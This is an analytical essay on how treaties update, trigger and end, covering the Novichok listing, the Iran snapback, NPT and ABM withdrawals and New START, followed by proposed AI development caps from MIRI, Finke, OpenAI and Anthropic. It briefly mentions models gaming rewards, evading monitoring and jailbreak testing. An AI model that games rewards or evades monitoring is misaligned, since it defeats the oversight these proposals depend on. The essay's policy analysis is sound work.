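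On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. The Soviet Union had developed the Novichok agents in secret, and one of its chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, had published their structures in a book in 2008. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban already made it illegal to use them as weapons, but states had no specific duty to declare them because they weren't on any of the convention's schedules.

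The convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to the lists, which needs no ratification:

1. A state sends a proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
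4. If a party objects, the conference of all the parties decides at its next session.
5. The change takes effect 180 days after the OPCW notifies the parties of the approval, unless they choose another period.

Under Step 3, silence counts as consent, so a proposal that nobody opposes can become binding in about a year. A single objection delays the change but can't block it, unlike in the biological weapons talks.

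The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks on 16 October 2018. The Council recommended the change 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. Russia, which denied any part in the attack, objected and proposed its own list. After months of bargaining, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, adding Novichoks and some carbamate nerve agents. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020.

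The change took effect 27 months after the poisoning, which is quick for a weapons treaty. The dispute delayed it by about eight months, since without an objection it could have taken effect around October 2019. Nearly eight months also passed between the poisoning and the first proposal, because the convention has no trigger that starts the procedure after an attack. Still, the case shows that states can update a list even when one of them is the main suspect.

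The new list also soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, ten weeks after the change, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but wasn't on the list. A list of named chemicals will always have this weakness, since a chemist can alter a molecule faster than governments can amend an annex. The general ban still covered the attack, which is a good argument for pairing any precise threshold with a broader rule.

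### Snapback: a trigger designed to survive a veto

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants in the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States, along with the European Union. Western negotiators worried that once the UN Security Council had lifted its sanctions, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. They solved this in Security Council Resolution 2231 by reversing the default outcome:

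1. A participant notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another, which starts a 30-day clock.
2. The Council must vote on a resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council hasn't adopted that resolution when the 30 days end, the old sanctions return automatically.

A veto normally blocks sanctions, but under the Iran deal it can bring them back, because sanctions return after a complaint unless the Security Council passes a resolution to keep them lifted. If Britain complains about Iran and every other Council member wants to keep the sanctions lifted, Britain can veto their resolution and the sanctions return. A complaining state can therefore restore sanctions without proving a violation to a court or the Council, provided it is a permanent member or has one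 on its side.

Two attempts have tested the clause.

| | United States, 2020 | Britain, France and Germany, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the deal | Had left in May 2018 | Still participants |
| Notice to the Council | 20 August 2020 | 28 August 2025 |
| Council's response | 13 of the 15 members objected, and no vote took place | On 19 September, four members voted to keep sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained |
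| Result | Washington declared the sanctions restored, but hardly anyone agreed | Sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27–28 September, though Iran, Russia and China rejected this |

In 2020 the United States argued that it could still trigger the return of UN sanctions on Iran, and its argument was cleverer than its reception suggests. Resolution 2231 names the United States as a participant in the nuclear deal, and nothing in the resolution removes a state that later quits. Washington also argued that the Security Council's failure to vote didn't matter, since the sanctions return unless the Council acts. But President Trump had announced in 2018 that the United States was ending its participation, and even its closest European allies refused to accept that it could give up its duties under the deal and keep the right to complain. The UN didn't revive its sanctions machinery, and the Biden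 administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The drafters ensured that no veto could block the trigger, but they didn't say who would settle a dispute over whether a state was entitled to use it. Even an automatic clause depends on other states treating it as triggered.

The Europeans had no such problem in 2025, but their ability to trigger snapback was due to end with Resolution 2231 on 18 October, ten years after the deal took effect. After that, restoring sanctions would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Because snapback took effect 30 days after a complaint, the Europeans had to complain by about 18 September.

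By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60% purity, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%, and had restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. In July the Europeans offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with Washington, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. Iran reached an agreement with the inspectors in September, but the Europeans thought it fell short.

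On 19 September, the resolution to keep sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed, so Britain and France didn't need their vetoes. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the arrangement by six months and lost by the same margin.

Iran, Russia and China argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves by failing to deliver its economic benefits and by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023. They also said the Europeans had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure. On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020, after Iran's first violations, and had spent years trying to resolve the matter.

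The text of the resolution favours the Europeans. It requires only that a participant give notice that it believes another has failed to perform, and doesn't require the complainant to have kept its own commitments. But Russia and China are two of Iran's most important economic partners, so their refusal to recognise the sanctions weakens them whoever is right about the law.

Snapback worked as drafted in 2025, but the Europeans triggered it more than six years after Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019. They held back mainly because the clause could only restore all the UN sanctions at once. That would probably have ended the deal, and Iranian officials had threatened to leave the NPT in response. A trigger that could restore a few sanctions at a time would have been easier to use against the early, smaller violations. The Europeans seem to have finally acted because their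 power to restore the sanctions was about to expire.

### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

Many arms treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The state must give notice and describe the events. This is a change-of-circumstances rule written into the treaty, and it is far easier to use than Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. Helfer notes that these treaties generally let the departing state judge whether its own reasons are good enough.

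The United States used a clause of this kind to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that tightly limited defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001. His administration cited the danger that terrorists or hostile states would acquire weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to deliver them.

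No single extraordinary event stands out in that explanation. The attacks of 11 September had involved airliners, not missiles, and Bush had already said in May that the country needed to move beyond the treaty. Instead, missile technology had gradually spread, and the United States wanted to test defences that the treaty banned. Russia called the decision a mistake but had no one to appeal to. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never come into force.

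North Korea's departure from the NPT was messier. The treaty requires a withdrawing state to give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. That is a short period. According to Finke, even four months would be only at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author analysed. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, citing inspectors' demand for access to two suspected waste sites and a joint American and South Korean military exercise. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

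On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was ending the suspension of its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said the withdrawal would take effect the next day because it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period. Other governments argued that the three months had to start again, but even by their count the period ended in April. The Security Council discussed the matter the day before that period ended and took no action.

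Finke points out that the United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate. The parties to the NPT have never formally settled the country's status, partly because a ruling either way would be awkward. If it left lawfully, any state can learn forbidden skills as a member and then leave. If it is still a member, it is violating the treaty and the other parties can't stop it. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

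The notice period gives the other parties time to negotiate or apply pressure, and in 1993 it helped produce a deal. But it can't make them willing to act. The requirement to give reasons is even weaker, because no court or council has to accept the reasons.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, ended without either side invoking extraordinary events. It took effect in February 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and let each inspect the other's bases. Its ten-year term could be extended by up to five years, and the two sides agreed to the full extension in early 2021, days before the treaty was due to expire.

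Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation in New START, though the treaty has no clause on suspension. It said it would keep to the numerical limits, but it allowed no inspections and stopped supplying data. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The two governments reached no formal agreement on this, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

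The gap after the original START treaty expired in December 2009 was easier to close because the two countries were already negotiating its replacement, and inspections resumed after a little over a year. In 2026 they had no replacement ready. They had also used New START's only extension in 2021, so they would have needed a new agreement to resume inspections even if both governments had been willing.

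## Proposed agreements to limit AI development

New START expired with no successor ready. Several groups have drafted limits on AI development, or rules for ending such limits, without waiting for governments to start negotiating.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. MIRI warns in its *Summary* that building a superhuman AI with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text of the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The halt could last for decades.

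### Two lines for training

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so their proposal limits compute instead.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data in advance and uses only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors must both agree in writing |
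| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The upper threshold is a tenth of the EU's, and 50 to 100 models already exceeded it by mid-2025. Many of those models are free to download, so the draft lets people keep using them but bans training them further at large scale.

The procedure for keeping the lines current has four steps:

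1. A staff of experts, the Coalition Technical Body, tests models that developers have trained within the limits.
2. If the tests show that the limits have become too loose, the staff's director-general proposes new ones.
3. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can impose the change immediately, for 30 days.
4. After that the change lapses unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto.

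The staff can also pause a training run, or a whole class of them, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". That is a capability trigger, but the draft doesn't define "worrisome".

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same lines and 30-day emergency power, but spreads control much more widely.

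| Subject | Book-site version | Version of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, which can admit others |
| Changing a training limit | A majority of members voting, if they can't reach consensus within 24 hours | Either country can block the change |
| Exceptions to the ban | Two-thirds of the council | The staff decide, subject to a veto |
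| No answer to a request to train between the lines | Counts as approval after 30 days, unless the agency extends the time | The run can't start |
| Amending the treaty itself | Every party must accept | The council alone decides, by consensus |

In the book-site version, ten of the 15 council members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to raise or lower the limit for the whole world, even if the United States and China objected. Neither country would be likely to sign such an agreement. The later version gives the two countries full control, and every other member is bound by amendments it had no vote on.

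The later version is also unclear about whether the staff can change the limits themselves. Article III has them "propose" changes, while Article XIV lets them make changes subject to a veto. If a council member ignores a routine change, it fails under Article III but stands under Article XIV.

Both versions call for a review conference every three years. In the later one, all parties may attend, but only the council can change the treaty. Scher and colleagues chose three years rather than the five common in arms treaties because AI develops quickly, and they concede that three years may still be too long.

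### Why a fixed limit loosens

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year.

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train on the day the treaty takes effect, 100 times the limit. At the first review, three years later, it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the ban would still cover it. After about four years and two months, nearly two years before the second review, it would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer could apply to train it legally. After a little over eight years, the model would fall below the lower threshold, and its developer wouldn't have to tell anyone. To stay as strict as it was at first, the limit would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP by the first review.

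To address this, the draft also prohibits or controls research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and other approaches to building AI. If this halved the pace of algorithmic progress, the four years in the example would become eight. But progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is estimated to have cut compute needs 7.2-fold by itself. Another jump of that size, on top of the usual trend, would make the dangerous model legal after about two years and five months, before the first review.

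A research ban is also much harder to check than a limit on chips, because an algorithm is easier to hide than a large data centre, which shows up on satellite images and electricity bills. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They point out that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

The consensus rule is meant to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, and it does, but it also makes them equally hard to tighten. If the director-general makes an emergency cut after a breakthrough and one of the two countries objects, the old limit returns after 30 days. During a deadlock, the limit stays the same while the protection it provides shrinks by two-thirds a year. A better default would lower the limit automatically on a schedule and require consensus to stop the reduction,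 much as the original Montreal Protocol required a large majority to block its second cut.

### How the halt would end

Under Article XV the agreement has no end date. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend;
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence;
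- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a single, globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

None of these has a test, and none appears in the articles. In practice, the halt would end only when the United States and China agreed to end it, so either could prolong it indefinitely. That suits the draft's purpose, but a government that expects large economic benefits from AI might hesitate to sign without a clearer way out.

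Withdrawing gives a state little relief from the agreement. It may leave on 12 months' notice under the usual "extraordinary events" clause, but it must first hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. After leaving, it remains exposed to sanctions, cyberattacks and even military strikes if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers are difficult in practice, given North Korea's exit from the NPT. The United States and China seem especially unlikely to ship their chips abroad to comply with a treaty they are leaving.

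### Seven ways to relax a limit

Finke grades seven kinds of condition for raising a compute cap similar to MIRI's. The grades cover accuracy, verifiability, how much freedom a condition leaves each state (sovereignty), and how well similar conditions have worked before (precedent).

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
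| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Agreeing on the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Some of these grades seem too high. Finke gives the absence of incidents a high grade for verifiability, while conceding that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also deliberately cause an incident. A few years without incidents from capped models would be weak evidence of how uncapped models would behave.

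If lifting the cap depends on a global project that must include a particular country, that country can keep the cap in place by staying out.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking favours progress in preparedness, the only condition with a high mark for accuracy, but nobody knows how to write it as a treaty condition. Finke describes one attempt to measure resistance to misuse, in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to extract harmful answers from an AI system. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had used the first result as its condition, the parties would have raised the cap even though the defence could be broken within days.

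Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they couldn't agree by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

The agreement's weak point is that it ends after five years unless the parties act. A state that wants to be free of the cap only has to reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could have the power to move to the next phase, which would reduce this danger. Keeping the cap in force until the parties approve what comes next would be safer still, but fewer states might sign.

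### Where the four months come from

Finke would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice, a third of MIRI's period. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months to build, but the quickest construction of any frontier facility so far took about four. A member that gave notice when construction began could therefore leave at about the time such a fast build was finished.

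The reasoning holds only if the member notices on the first day. If its intelligence agencies take two months to work out what the building is for, the outsider gets a two-month start. The member would probably still have more chips, so it might catch up, but Finke's calculation doesn't allow for the time detection takes.

The size of the cap matters even more. Finke assumes a cap roughly equal to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. MIRI's cap is far lower. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so 1,600 could do it in about a week. Those 1,600 chips would cost around $50 million at 2025 prices and fit in an existing ordinary data centre. With a cap that low, construction times don't indicate how much warning the members would get.

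The states that stay also need time to negotiate, as they did with North Korea in 1993, which is a reason for a longer period. Four months is a reasonable guess for a cap set near the frontier, but it is less precise than it sounds because it is based on one record-breaking building project.

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could plausibly build frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships from 1922, was relatively successful. That treaty is an odd precedent because any party could end it for everyone after about 14 years, on two years' notice, and Japan did so.

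### A treaty that stops only on bad news

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The treaty would let developers train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could halt development if it found the risks unacceptable.

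MIRI's draft bans large training runs until somebody shows that they are safe, while the conditional treaty allows them until somebody shows that they are too dangerous. This makes the conditional treaty much easier to accept, and an outdated threshold does less damage because it only determines whom the institutes audit. But the treaty works only if the auditors catch the danger in time and are free to report it. A request from the White House was enough to delay the British institute's access to new models, and institutes with the power to halt development would face far more pressure.

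### Limits measured by perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could adopt these limits without a treaty. Under the two principles quoted by Downes (2026), the limits would evolve, and passing each one "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

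Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had suggested a measure eight days earlier. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of a text. The model gives each possible fragment a probability, and its *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss. A lower value of either means better predictions.

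According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures how well its models predict internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct fragment rose from about 37% to 47%.

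The main attraction of a perplexity cap is that, unlike a compute cap, it doesn't loosen as algorithms improve. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the compute, the model falls under a compute cap but still hits a cap on loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who makes this point and calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute". Developers can also predict loss before a large run and measure it before the later stages of training, so they would have some warning.

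Under Pachocki's proposed trigger, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. When its next model was about to cross a limit, the company would stop until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. If nobody acts, the limit stays in place, which is the right default for a safety measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

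Loss doesn't measure what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, so a limit at 0.89 would have blocked it but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

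The second drawback is that a company can shift the number through its choice of training data and test format. For instance, loss is an average per fragment of text, so it depends on how finely a company cuts up the text. A loss of 0.75 would become 0.90 if the same text were cut into one-sixth fewer fragments, even though the model's predictions of the whole text were no worse. Companies could prevent this by averaging over characters instead. It would be harder to stop a company from moving code from the first stage of training to a later one.

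Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on loss would push companies to seek gains from reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards can find ways to earn them that its developers never wanted.

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. Kaplan would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, as Anthropic found with its own AI research threshold.

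Neither side has settled who would verify compliance. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare trends but not levels. A common limit would need a common test. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside verification, while Kaplan raises the idea of evaluators working inside the companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to require such evaluators, with access like an employee's. Downes dismisses the OpenAI statement as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on Pachocki, who published data that helps OpenAI's competitors, but the numbers and milestones are still missing, so no company has promised anything specific.

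Companies that agree on a limit may also face claims under competition law. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported on 9 September that AI executives were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint across the industry. Nine days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. A signed limit would be much stronger evidence of an agreement than public statements. That may be one reason for each company to adopt the limits individually, as Pachocki suggests, though parallel public promises could still lead to a lawsuit.

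### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, does not limit training. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires governments to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments don't have to apply it to national security, and it largely excludes research on systems that aren't yet available for use.

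The principles in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence are broad enough to go out of date slowly. Its closest equivalent to a renegotiation trigger is Article 16, which requires each government to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. Each government decides for itself whether a use is incompatible with human rights, and the assessment has no deadline.

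Under Article 23, a Conference of the Parties discusses technological developments, recommends how to interpret the convention and considers amendments. The conference has no fixed schedule. The Council's secretary general calls a meeting when necessary, and must do so if the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, or a majority of the parties asks for one.

Amendments are slow because every party has to accept them after the conference gives its opinion and the Committee of Ministers approves the text. An amendment takes effect about three months after the last acceptance, so one government can block it by never replying. Withdrawing is quicker, since a party can leave at any time, without giving a reason, on roughly three months' notice.

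The convention needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature, but it was still not in force at the end of 2025, almost 16 months later.
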